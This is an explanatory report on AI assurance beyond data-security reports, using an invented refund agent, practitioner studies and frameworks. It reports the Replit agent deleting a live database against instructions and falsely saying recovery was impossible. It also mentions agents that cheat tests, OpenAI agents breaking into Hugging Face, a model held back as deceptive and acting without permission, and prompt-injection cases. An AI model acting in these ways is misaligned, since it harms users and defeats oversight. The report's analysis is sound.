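# Assurance for AI systems beyond data security: model behaviour, failure modes and accountability

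## What a security report covers and what AI assurance adds

Companies that buy software and online services commonly ask for evidence that the seller will protect their data. Two widely used documents are a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the seller's controls, meaning its rules, checks and technical safeguards. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security.

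A buyer of an AI system may also want to know whether it gives correct answers, whether it follows its instructions, and who is responsible when it makes a mistake. AI assurance is the work of producing evidence on such questions in a form that an outsider can check.

### Assurance and its neighbours

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence others can examine, that a stated claim about a system is true. The term comes from accountancy. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes assurance as measuring something about a system, process, product or organisation, evaluating the measurements and communicating the results. It also distinguishes trust from justified trust, which rests on reliable evidence. People can trust a system without good reason, or avoid one that deserves their trust.

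Before an audit, an organisation carries out a risk assessment to work out what could go wrong with its system, how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do. In *What boards should demand from AI*, Erika Legara, a data scientist who sits on corporate boards, treats this assessment as the foundation for the rest, arguing that auditors have no meaningful baseline without it.

An evaluation is a planned test of how a model or system behaves, with a stated scoring method. A tester might write 500 customer requests, decide the right response to each in advance, and count how often the system gives it. (DSIT uses "measure" for this kind of data-gathering and reserves "evaluate" for judging risks and comparing results with agreed benchmarks.) An audit is an independent examination of whether a system, or the arrangements around it, conforms to defined standards or policies. An auditor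 may use evaluations, but may also work entirely from documents and interviews.

Writers disagree about how audit and assurance relate. Legara reserves "assurance" for the formal opinion that a qualified, independent party issues at the end of an audit. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the word more broadly, to include work by the firm that develops a system, the firm that deploys it or an outside specialist, and treats auditing as one specialism within assurance. The broader sense fits the definition above, because a company can lay out evidence for others to examine before an auditor is involved. But in this sense, an "AI assurance report" may not have involved anyone independent, so a reader has to check who wrote it.

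Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, a practitioner can give reasonable assurance, which Legara compares to a financial audit, or limited assurance, which is closer to a review.

### What information security protects

Data-security assurance gives confidence that information and the systems holding it are protected against unauthorised access, alteration and loss. Specialists usually divide this aim into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives an example of how each can fail. Confidentiality means that only the right people can access the information; it fails when criminals obtain clients' login details and sell them. Integrity means that data is stored reliably,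 without damage or erasure; it fails when a staff member accidentally deletes a row from a file. Availability means that the organisation and its clients can reach the information when they need it; it fails when the database goes offline and the backups are inadequate.

Integrity in this sense applies to the stored record. A support agent can read an undamaged order record, draw the wrong conclusion and give the customer a wrong answer without any loss of data integrity.

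Security work on AI systems has the same aims but must also address some additional attacks. In its *Information security and integrity* guidance, the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, expects organisations to assess data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), theft of the model, and model inversion, in which an attacker uses the model's outputs to infer personal information about people in the training data. The guidance also includes familiar measures such as penetration testing, encryption, limits on staff access and disaster recovery plans.

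### How a SOC 2 report works

SOC 2 is a scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the AICPA. An accountant examines a service organisation, meaning a company that provides services to other businesses, and judges its controls against AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The five categories in the title cover the following:

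- Security: protection of information and systems against unauthorised access, unauthorised disclosure and damage.
- Availability: whether information and systems are there for people to use. The AICPA sets no minimum level of performance under this heading and leaves out functionality, the specific functions that a system performs.
- Processing integrity: whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised.
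- Confidentiality: protection of information that the company has designated as confidential, from the moment it collects or creates it until disposal.
- Privacy: how the company collects, uses, keeps, discloses and disposes of personal information.

A company can commission a report on one or more of these categories. Common criteria apply to all five, including criteria for risk assessment, access control, change management and the monitoring of controls. Security requires only the common criteria, while each of the other categories adds its own. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) notes that the AICPA's 2022 revision changed only the "points of focus", the explanatory notes under each criterion. Proposals to revise SOC 2 itself followed in 2026.

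Processing integrity comes closest to covering whether a system does its job. The AICPA says it concerns whether systems achieve their purpose and perform their intended functions without error, delay or omission. To meet the criteria, a company defines its processing specifications, checks inputs against them, detects and corrects errors, and keeps records of inputs and outputs. The accounting firm Baker Tilly says controls here could include some specific to AI, such as testing a model for accuracy and bias before deployment, recording every model update and monitoring for deterioration afterwards.

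The processing integrity category is optional, though. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists only security, availability, confidentiality and privacy as the categories in the company's SOC 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026. A customer should not infer from the omission that OpenAI's processing is either good or bad, because it shows only what the report covers.

What a SOC 2 report covers also depends on what the company has promised. Many of the criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and those objectives are the company's commitments to its customers, plus the system requirements that follow from them and from relevant laws or industry guidelines. Companies usually make these commitments in contracts, service agreements and public statements. If a company has promised its customers round-the-clock service and encrypted storage but nothing about the accuracy of automated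 replies, the accountant has no commitment on accuracy to work from.

Reports come in two types. A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on the system description and on whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a stated period, often a year, and describes the accountant's tests and their results. For example, if managers must review staff access rights every quarter, a Type 1 report covers whether that rule is suitably designed, and a Type 2 report also covers whether the accountant found that managers had done the reviews.

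According to the *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report consists of a description of the system, a written assertion by management, and the accountant's own report. Management writes the description, which covers infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data, and sets the scope of the whole report. That scope can be narrow. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report* for 2023 covers 18 data centre sites in Düsseldorf and Frankfurt and five services: space for equipment, physical security, cooling, fire protection and power. It excludes internet access and several other network services from the same company, so customers who buy those get no assurance about them from the report.

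Suppliers raise a similar problem. When a company depends on another firm for part of its service, management can include that firm's relevant controls in the description or carve them out. If the company's product runs on another firm's AI model and management carves out that firm's controls, the accountant's opinion would not cover them.

People often call a report "clean" when the accountant's opinion has no qualifications. In their clean opinion on Digital Realty, the accountants conclude that the controls operated effectively "in all material respects" and gave reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments. They also warn that people can make errors or get around controls, and that conditions may change after the period ends. The report also provides for management's response to testing exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work as described. A report can therefore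 have a clean opinion even if some individual tests failed, so a careful buyer reads the test results as well as the opinion.

### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate adds

ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages security risk. To conform, the organisation must run an information security management system, which involves assessing its risks, choosing how to treat them, training staff, checking its own performance and making improvements. The standard's annex lists 93 controls, which ISO groups as organisational, people, physical and technological. An organisation has some freedom to fit these controls to its risks, but it cannot claim conformity if it omits any of the core requirements in clauses 4 to 10 (IEC, 2022).

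Certification is voluntary. A certification body audits the organisation and issues the certificate, and an accreditation body may have confirmed that the certification body is competent. Like a SOC 2 report, a certificate applies only to a stated scope. OpenAI's, for example, covers its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. A certificate shows that the organisation has a conforming process for managing security risk within that scope. Unlike a Type 2 SOC 2 report, it does not include the auditor's detailed tests and their results.

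So a Type 2 report establishes that named controls existed, suited their purpose and operated over a stated period, while an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate establishes that an organisation manages its security risks in a recognised way. (AI has a management-system standard of its own, ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from 2023.)

### The questions left over

A buyer who has read both documents still has to ask how often the AI system handles real customers' requests correctly, and whether it stays within its instructions when a request is odd or a customer is pushy. Processing integrity partly addresses these questions if the company has included it and has written accuracy into its specifications.

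The buyer also needs to know how the system fails. A failure mode is a specific way the system can go wrong, and a useful description of one gives its trigger, its effect, how often it happens and how easily anyone would notice. An average accuracy score does not include these details. Two systems can each be right 98 times in 100 even if one makes harmless mistakes and the other sends money to the wrong people.

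The AICPA's criteria require a company to hold individuals accountable for their internal-control responsibilities, such as the quarterly access review. A company can meet this requirement without deciding who corrects a wrong decision by the AI system, who compensates the customer, or who has the authority to switch the system off.

The answers depend on whether the examination covers a model, an AI system or an organisation. A model is the trained network alone. An AI system is the model as deployed, with its instructions, data sources, tools, safeguards and human operators. An organisation is the company with its policies, staff and lines of responsibility. Legara's examples of an AI audit include checking an organisation's management practices against ISO/IEC 42001 and checking whether a specific model performs within approved limits. A good result for one does not guarantee a good result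 for another, because a capable model can behave badly under unclear instructions and a well-run company can deploy a weak model.

Responsibility is also often split between companies. The provider develops a model or system and supplies it to others, and the deployer uses it in its own work or service. One company can be both. When they are separate, the provider knows how it trained and tested the model, while the deployer knows what instructions it wrote, which records it connected and what its customers ask for.

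### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, an online retailer runs a support agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as writing replies. The agent answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to $200 without anyone's approval. It handles 10,000 conversations a month. An outside provider supplies the model. The retailer, as deployer, wrote the instructions and connected the model to its order database and refund tool.

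The retailer has a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report covering security, availability and confidentiality. The buyer is a clothing brand deciding whether to sell through the retailer's site. As a prospective business partner, it can ask to see the report.

| Subject | What the buyer learns from the report | What the buyer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and order records | Controls against unauthorised access operated during the period | Whether the agent interprets the records correctly |
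| Uptime | Controls supported the availability that the retailer had promised | Whether the agent's answers were right while it was running |
| The $200 limit | If the retailer listed the limit as a control, whether it worked when the accountant tested it | Whether customers were entitled to the refunds below $200 |
| Software changes | Whether staff followed the procedure for approving changes | Whether the agent behaves as before after a change of model or instructions |
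| The model provider | Whether the retailer included or carved out the provider's controls | How well the model handles refund requests |
| Responsibility | That the retailer holds staff accountable for their control duties | Who puts things right after the agent wrongly refuses a refund |

If the retailer had added processing integrity, the second and third rows might look different. The accountant would have examined controls over the accuracy and authorisation of processing. If the retailer's specifications had defined a correct refund, those controls would have included a way to catch incorrect ones. How much the buyer learned would depend on how the retailer wrote the specifications.

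The $200 limit also applies only to individual refunds, so it doesn't cap the total. If each of the month's 10,000 conversations ended in one $200 refund, the agent would pay out $2 million without breaching the limit. Nobody expects that, but the buyer would need evidence about the agent's behaviour to estimate the likely total of wrongly paid refunds.

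## Why practitioners say security controls are not enough, and the replies

A buyer might hope to fill these gaps by asking for a more thorough security report. Auditors, safety engineers and some security specialists argue that this would not help much, because controlling access and making good decisions are separate matters. Applied to the refund agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. Security controls limit who can do what. The retailer's refund tool accepts requests from the agent's account and rejects any refund above $200.
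2. An AI system can do harm within those limits. Suppose the agent misreads the returns policy and pays $150 to a customer who has no right to it. The account was valid, the amount was within the limit and the log is complete.
3. A test of the control gives the same result whether the agent's decisions are usually right or often wrong.
4. Anyone who wants to know how often they are right therefore needs separate evidence.

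The argument depends mostly on step 3. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds a month, of which 10 are wrong in March and 100 are wrong in April. An accountant who checks that every refund came from the right account and stayed within $200 finds no exceptions in either month. To tell the months apart, the accountant would have to compare refunds with the returns policy, which is a different test and requires someone to have defined a correct refund.

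These problems are not unique to AI, since a human clerk with the same authority could misread the same policy, and ordinary software can also pay the wrong people. But companies train and supervise their clerks and review samples of their work, rather than treating access controls as evidence of competence. Ordinary software normally produces the same output from the same input, and a programmer can trace an error to a rule in the code. A language model may respond differently to two wordings of the same request, so a run of correct refunds is weaker evidence that the next one will be correct than it would be with ordinary software.

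### Who makes the argument

An article on the blog of ISACA, the professional association for information-systems auditors, makes a version of this argument. In its opening example, a customer asks why a system declined their claim, and the business can offer only a confidence score. The article concludes that a model can be "secure and still be harmful" and lists security and resilience as one of six areas that independent assurance should examine. The others are accountability, control of changes, technical performance, compliance and fairness, and the quality of the records.

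The ISACA author also suggests three questions for the team behind any live model: who approved it, what changed in the last 90 days, and what the team did after its last wrong decision. A SOC 2 report could help answer the second question, since it covers change management. It would help answer the third only if the company had controls for finding wrong decisions. Many of ISACA's members do this kind of work for a living, and the article offers an anecdote rather than data, though its reasoning doesn't depend on the anecdote.

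Safety engineers commonly use "security" to mean protecting a system from attackers and "safety" to mean protecting people and their surroundings from the system. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in a 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits that AI assessments should borrow a concept from work on self-driving vehicles, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. For the refund agent, it might list the products, languages and reasons for return that the retailer expects the agent to handle. The retailer could then look for hazards within those conditions, whether or not an attacker is involved.

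Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argues that his profession has concentrated on confidentiality and availability and neglected integrity, which AI makes more important. ISO's example applies "integrity" to stored records, but Schneier also uses the word to cover whether a system processes information correctly. By that definition, a wrong refund is an integrity failure and therefore a security problem. Schneier and the ISACA author would label the problem differently, but both would want evidence about the refund decision itself.

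The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, applied the argument to SOC 2 in an August 2026 note. In October, the AICPA, the institute behind SOC 2, joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a separate certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). This suggests that the AICPA does not expect a SOC 2 report to cover everything buyers want to know about AI.

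Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance executives, has reached a similar position on financial reporting. Its framework for companies that use AI in this work (FEI, 2026) sets out four ways to check what the system produces, which companies can combine: human review at important decision points, tests against known correct answers, comparison with an independent second model, and analysis of trends and anomalies. The framework works within existing rules on internal control, so these checks add to a company's other controls and do not replace them.

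### The Replit case

An incident in July 2025 shows how an AI system can do damage with valid access. Replit offers a service in which an AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application and had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then ran commands that deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. In his public account of the episode, Lemkin said that the agent had told him he could not restore the data, but that Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it.

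The agent had access to the database because Lemkin was using it to build the application. There was no intruder and no stolen password, and an access log would have shown an authorised account running permitted commands.

But the case also supports the defenders of security controls. Keeping development work away from live data and giving each account only the access it needs are long-established practices. With proper separation, the same commands would have failed or destroyed only a test copy. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically. That remedy restricts access and doesn't depend on the agent's judgement improving.

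So the incident is partly a failure of access control. Lemkin banned changes only in a conversation, and nothing in the software enforced the ban. Companies should turn such instructions into limits that the software enforces where they can.

The refund agent is a harder problem because paying refunds is its job, so the retailer can't take away its permission to pay them. Separate databases also wouldn't have prevented the false statement about recovery, which could have led Lemkin to give up on data he could still restore.

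### What practitioners rely on

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed recent account of practice. It reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners in sectors including telecommunications, defence, banking, aviation and government. The interviews covered how organisations establish trust when they use generative AI to develop software or build it into their products.

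The interviewees largely agreed that a "trustworthy" system does what it should, does it consistently and does nothing else. Security is part of this definition. A defence architect gave the example of a system that secretly contacts a server as unwanted behaviour, and an insurance practitioner mentioned the absence of data leaks as well as repeatable results. But a system that leaks no data could still fail to do what it should.

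They differed more on how to establish trust. Bosch and colleagues group their methods into four approaches, which organisations often combine.

| Approach | What people rely on | Example from the interviews | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Results in use, with feedback from users | A supplier of airline crew-planning software keeps measuring outcomes | Errors continue when feedback is slow or absent |
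| Engineering | Staged tests, quality checks and risk analysis | A consultant on underwater vehicles divides an autonomous mission into some 250 parts | Methods for AI are still under development |
| Statistical | An acceptable range of results, with monitoring for change | A defence architect accepts varied wording if the facts are correct | Customers struggle to define the acceptable range |
| Containment | Restrictions around a model that people do not trust | A government platform hides personal data from the model | Duplicate models and separate data stores cost money |

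Containment is the approach closest to ordinary security. It can include strict isolation and data masking, but also measures to improve the quality of answers, such as limiting a bank's customer assistant to the bank's own documents or using a second model to check the first. The other three approaches depend on observing or testing what the system does.

Interviewees in the study by Kazman's team named evaluation more often than any other method. One said evaluation must also catch agents that "cheat", for example by writing a fixed answer into the code to pass a test without solving the problem. Nearly all interviewees treated human review as the current default, and one bank requires it for every AI system. Several warned that AI now produces work faster than people can check it.

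One incident from the study resembles the second step of the argument. Engineers gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a trial, the vehicle left its course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The consultant who described the incident blamed the skipped tests, not a security breach.

The crew-planning developer questioned whether AI had changed much. Airlines have relied for decades on optimisation software whose workings they cannot see, and about 10,000 crew members may look at a schedule and wonder why they did not get the shift they wanted. His answer for both AI and the older software was to keep measuring outcomes, which still supports the conclusion that people need evidence about how a system behaves.

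Bosch and colleagues chose interviewees for variety, not to represent the whole industry, and concentrated on software engineering. Their study shows what some experienced people do, but not how common each approach is or how well it works.

ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026) gives some idea of how far practice lags behind in financial firms. It reports responses from 261 people, all either clients of ACA, a compliance consultancy, or members of a compliance society. People reviewed AI outputs on an ongoing basis at 60% of the respondents' firms, but only 38% of the firms had a formal programme for testing or validating those outputs. While 81% of respondents thought their oversight matched the risk, only 51% were confident they could produce documents to show it at short notice.

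The survey results are also a reason not to neglect security. Information security was the most common concern, named by 68%, yet no single technical control was in use at more than 36% of firms. These figures are at best a rough guide to companies such as the retailer, because ACA has a commercial interest in the subject and most of the firms use AI only internally. Still, they suggest that many firms have more to do on both security and testing.

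### What agent developers disclose

Public disclosures suggest that security evidence and behavioural evidence often do not come together, which gives buyers more reason to worry about the difference. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what was publicly known about 30 prominent AI agents at the end of 2025. They searched product documents, websites and published papers, and invited the companies to correct the entries. They did not test the agents.

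They found a documented compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents, but internal safety results for only five and information on third-party testing for only seven. Only four agents had their own system card, a document describing a system's risks and the tests its developer has done. A system card for the underlying model covers less, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions.

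These figures count agents, and some developers have more than one. The compliance standards include SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP, the American government's scheme for cloud security, but also ISO/IEC 42001, which is not a security standard. So although five agents have no documented standard, we cannot tell exactly how many of the others have a security certificate. Even so, public evidence of compliance is far more common than published safety results.

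The pattern is especially relevant to the retailer because companies often build customer-service agents on business platforms. Staufer and colleagues found that these platforms tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, lists SOC 2 among the compliance credentials for its Breeze product and has had an outside firm try to break into Breeze, but it publishes neither the method nor the results of the test. Breeze requires human approval for actions by default, but customers can set up agents that run without it.

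The supplier of such a platform cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. The same is true of the model provider and the retailer, and security certification of either company would not include a test of refund decisions.

A company that discloses no test results may still have tested its agent carefully and shared the results only with customers. Companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 index entries, and the products may have changed since 2025. A buyer can often find a security credential on the seller's website but will probably have to ask for behavioural evidence.

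### Why behavioural evidence depends on security

Defenders of security evidence can point out that every behavioural test relies on it. Suppose the retailer tests the agent on 500 refund requests and it does well. A week later, an employee changes its instructions without approval, and the agent starts accepting returns without proof of purchase. The test results no longer apply to the system the retailer is running. An attacker who tampered with the model, the test questions or the records of the results could also make the evidence worthless.

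One reply is that controls over access and changes help to show that the system in use is the one the retailer tested, and that nobody has altered the test results. Trusting a test therefore requires security, but the test is still needed because a well-protected agent can keep making the same mistake. A buyer should ask for evidence of both security and testing, and check that it all refers to the same version of the system.

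Attackers also cause some of the bad behaviour that worries buyers. In a prompt injection, someone tries to override an AI system's instructions by placing text where the system will read it. Staufer and colleagues report that security researchers found such weaknesses in Perplexity's Comet, an AI web browser that could treat text on a malicious page as a command. They found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, and the documented incidents were concentrated among browser agents.

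A defence architect in the interview study described a similar problem, in which a prompt injection during an internal test made his organisation's system "talk about puppies instead of ships". The only remedy he could offer was a full reset, which would also erase what the system had learned. Security testing can find such weaknesses before an attacker does, and in these cases it also produces evidence about the system's behaviour.

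It is uncertain how much of the problem this covers. A list of security incidents naturally contains attacks, so it cannot show what share of all harmful behaviour attackers cause. The line between an attack and ordinary use is also blurred for the refund agent. A customer who hides instructions in a message is plainly attacking the system. One who falsely claims that a parcel never arrived is committing fraud through the normal channel, and one who describes a real problem badly may get the wrong answer without doing anything wrong. Security specialists usually test for the first case, but the retailer needs to know about all three.

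Poor evidence about a model's behaviour can also undermine security. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities.

### Whether SOC 2 can cover outputs

Another reply is that SOC 2 can already include the missing evidence under its optional processing integrity category. The category's wording does not exclude decisions made by an AI model.

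This is a reasonable reading, and a company that follows it will have better evidence than one that reports on security alone. The value of that evidence depends on how precise the specification is. An accountant can examine "At least 98% of refund decisions match the returns policy, in a monthly sample that two trained employees check" much more easily than "The agent handles refunds accurately."

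Writing such a specification means accepting that the system will sometimes be wrong and deciding how many errors are acceptable. The defence architect in the interview study said that success was "no longer digital, on or off". He found that even customers who agreed had trouble saying what range of results they would accept. A company can avoid that difficulty by leaving processing integrity out of its SOC 2 report.

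Examining a control is also different from measuring the system. An accountant might confirm that two employees checked the sample every month and investigated low scores. The accountant's opinion would give the buyer confidence in that procedure, but the buyer would still need to see the results to find out whether the score was 98% or 91%.

### How the security frameworks are changing

The AICPA now proposes to put AI into SOC 2 explicitly. According to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, its October draft of the Trust Services Criteria adds points of focus on the following subjects:

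- how a company governs its use of AI
- how it monitors its models
- attempts to manipulate a system through its prompts
- poisoning of the data behind a model
- whether the company tells people that AI produced an output
- how it looks after training data
- the risks of letting a system make decisions automatically

Prompt manipulation and data poisoning fit easily within security. Model monitoring and the risks of automated decisions are closer to what the retailer's buyer wants to know. The Cloud Security Alliance's note predates this draft, so readers who rely on it for SOC 2's treatment of AI should also consider the proposals.

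The proposed changes are not yet in force. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the changes, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies can adopt them earlier. A buyer who receives a SOC 2 report in 2027 should check which version of the criteria the accountant used.

The effect will also depend on how accountants treat the new points of focus. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the AICPA's 2022 guide, a company's controls do not have to address every point of focus. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls meet the criterion in all important respects. If the AICPA keeps that approach, a company could receive a clean opinion without a specific control for each AI subject on the list.

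Even so, at least one large accounting firm expects AI to affect much of a SOC examination. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a notice for a training session, lists model reliability, bias and explainability among the risks to monitor, along with security and privacy. It also says AI may affect management's description of the system.

The AICPA is also revising the rules for that description, and in November 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed update, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (isaacobannon, 2026). For AI, the useful change would be a requirement to identify the models a service depends on and the decisions they make. Buyers could then see whether the report covers the part of the service that concerns them. They can already ask the seller for this information.

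The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also been extending its cybersecurity guidance to AI. The preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence and protection against attacks that use AI. NIST covers subjects beyond security in its AI Risk Management Framework, which lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with others such as validity and reliability, safety, and fairness.

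### What survives of the argument

The claim that security evidence has nothing to do with an AI system's behaviour is wrong. How much it helps depends on the cause of the failure. Here are four ways in which the refund agent could wrongly pay a customer $150, all within its limit:

| Cause of the wrong refund | What security evidence can show | What else the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| An employee changes the agent's instructions without approval | Whether controls over access and changes worked | Confirmation that the tested version is the one in use |
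| A customer's message contains text that overrides the instructions | Whether testers tried such attacks and what happened | The success rate of attacks suited to refunds |
| A customer lies about a missing parcel | Usually only that the customer and agent used valid accounts | Tests with false claims, and a record of losses from fraud |
| The agent misreads the policy for an honest customer | That the payment was within the agent's permissions | Tests of refund decisions against the policy |

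The argument is strongest for the last case, in which the system makes an error even though every access is valid and nobody intends harm. Better access control will not reveal how often such errors happen. A company can widen its security examination to include them, but only by defining correct behaviour and checking for it, which would produce the evidence the critics asked for.

Hard limits can still reduce how much of that evidence a buyer needs. If the retailer capped total unapproved refunds at $20,000 a month, the buyer would know the most the agent could wrongly pay out, however badly it behaved. A rough estimate of its error rate might then be enough. But the cap would not help customers whose valid claims the agent refused, and it could lead to more such refusals once the month's money ran out.

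## Stating what is to be assured and how good it must be

The clothing brand needs a claim about the agent's decisions, worded so that evidence could prove it false, whether or not the retailer caps its refunds. "Our refund agent is trustworthy" is no use because the retailer could keep saying it after almost any result.

Powell and Oswald's (2024) report for the Alan Turing Institute, *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, offers a more useful starting point. Like the practitioners in the interview study, they want a system to do what it should and nothing else, but they also ask whether it suits the specific use and complies with the values of the organisation deploying it. To apply these criteria, the retailer still has to specify what the agent should do, for whom, and how often it may fail.

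### Fixing the scope

The retailer in the invented example could set the limits of its claim like this:

| Part of the scope | The retailer's entry | Why the clothing brand needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 12: a named model version with its instructions, tools and returns policy | Results from an older release may not apply |
| Use | Questions and refund requests about orders on the site, including other brands' goods | The claim has to cover the brand's own clothes |
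| Users | Logged-in customers who write in English | The agent may do worse in other languages |
| Permitted actions | Look up the customer's own orders and pay one refund of up to $200 per conversation | A new tool would create new ways to fail |
| Period | 1 April to 30 June 2027 | Customers, products and policies change |
| Excluded uses | Gift cards and reports of injury, which the agent must pass to a person | The claim gives no confidence about these |

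Exclusions can make a weak agent look good. If the retailer excluded every request involving a damaged item, it would remove many of the hardest decisions. The brand should therefore ask what share of conversations the claim leaves out.

The failures need definitions as well. A wrongful refund could mean any payment that the returns policy did not allow, given the order record and what the customer said. By that definition, a refund to a customer who lies convincingly about a missing parcel isn't a failure if the agent followed the policy, so the retailer has to track fraud separately. A false statement of policy could mean any statement that contradicts the published returns policy, even if the customer never acts on it.

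### Working out the threshold

The retailer's main claim, made with 95% confidence, is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations within this scope contain a wrongful refund or a false statement of policy.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from the harm the retailer is willing to bear. Suppose a named manager accepts a risk of losing up to $2,000 a month in direct losses from wrongful refunds. Each refund can cost at most $200, so the retailer can afford 10 wrongful refunds in its 10,000 monthly conversations, or 1 in 1,000. The calculation works only if the refund tool blocks a second payment in the same conversation.

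If the retailer raised the agent's refund limit from $200 to $2,000, a single mistake could use up the whole allowance. To keep the same cap on losses, the retailer would need a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

An error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. In the earlier example, the agent paid 1,000 refunds a month, of which 10 were wrong in March and 100 in April. If it made no false statements, it was right at the limit in March and at ten times the limit in April. March's 10 wrong refunds were 0.1% of conversations but 1% of refunds, which sounds much worse. A buyer should check which rate a seller is quoting.

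The 95% describes the strength of the evidence, not the share of conversations the agent handles correctly. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a test that meets this standard would wrongly pass the agent at most 5% of the time. A company whose system could injure someone might ask for 99% confidence and a lower failure rate, which would require more test conversations.

The threshold is a long-run rate, so monthly counts will vary around it. An agent whose true rate was exactly 1 in 1,000 would have more than 10 failures in about four months out of ten, just by chance. If the retailer wants a promise that no month will have more than 10 failures, it has to state that as a separate, stricter claim.

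### Harms that money does not measure

The $2,000 figure counts only what the retailer loses. Some of the agent's mistakes cost the retailer nothing, or even save it money, and these need thresholds of their own. The retailer might choose the following:

| Harm | Why refund losses miss it | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses a valid claim | The retailer keeps the money | Fewer than 1 in 200 valid claims |
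| The agent refuses more valid claims from people who write poor English | An average over all customers can hide the difference | The same 1 in 200, checked for this group alone |
| The agent says it has paid a refund when it hasn't | No money has left the account | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations |
| The agent reveals another customer's address | The harm falls on a person, and one case could be serious | No cases |

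The threshold for refusals is particularly important because an agent could satisfy the main claim, and never pay a wrongful refund, by turning down every request with a vague apology. Setting the two thresholds together stops the retailer from meeting one by failing the other.

Testing cannot prove that an agent will never reveal an address. If even one disclosure is unacceptable, the retailer should prevent it in software by giving the agent access only to the records of the customer it is talking to.

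A company can also set a threshold by comparison, for example that the agent makes no more mistakes than the human staff it replaces. This is easy to explain, but the standard falls if the staff get worse. The company can prevent this by recording the staff's error rate at the start.

### What AI developers commit to

The retailer's calculation combines how often a failure may happen with how much each one may cost. Leading AI developers have not published an equivalent for the far worse harms they say they want to prevent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which are their policies on identifying and controlling catastrophic risks from their most capable models. It scores each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear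 power. A company scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention it and 100% if its commitment was exemplary.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, either. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as an example, a standard that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round the model's restrictions succeed.

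The weakest part of what the study calls risk treatment was "assurance processes", with a median score of 6% and a best score of 30%. The term is narrower here than elsewhere and means ways of producing positive evidence of safety when security and safeguards against misuse are no longer enough, mainly to address the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Companies again had more to show on security than on behaviour. The best score for security measures was 74%, which Amazon earned with nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses.

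These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Still, an outsider can't check whether a company has met a threshold it never stated. The researchers call their criteria aspirational and acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The scores do not reflect the new version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026.

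A standard can stop a release even without a published numerical threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what work it had done. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and would continue with tasks without asking permission.

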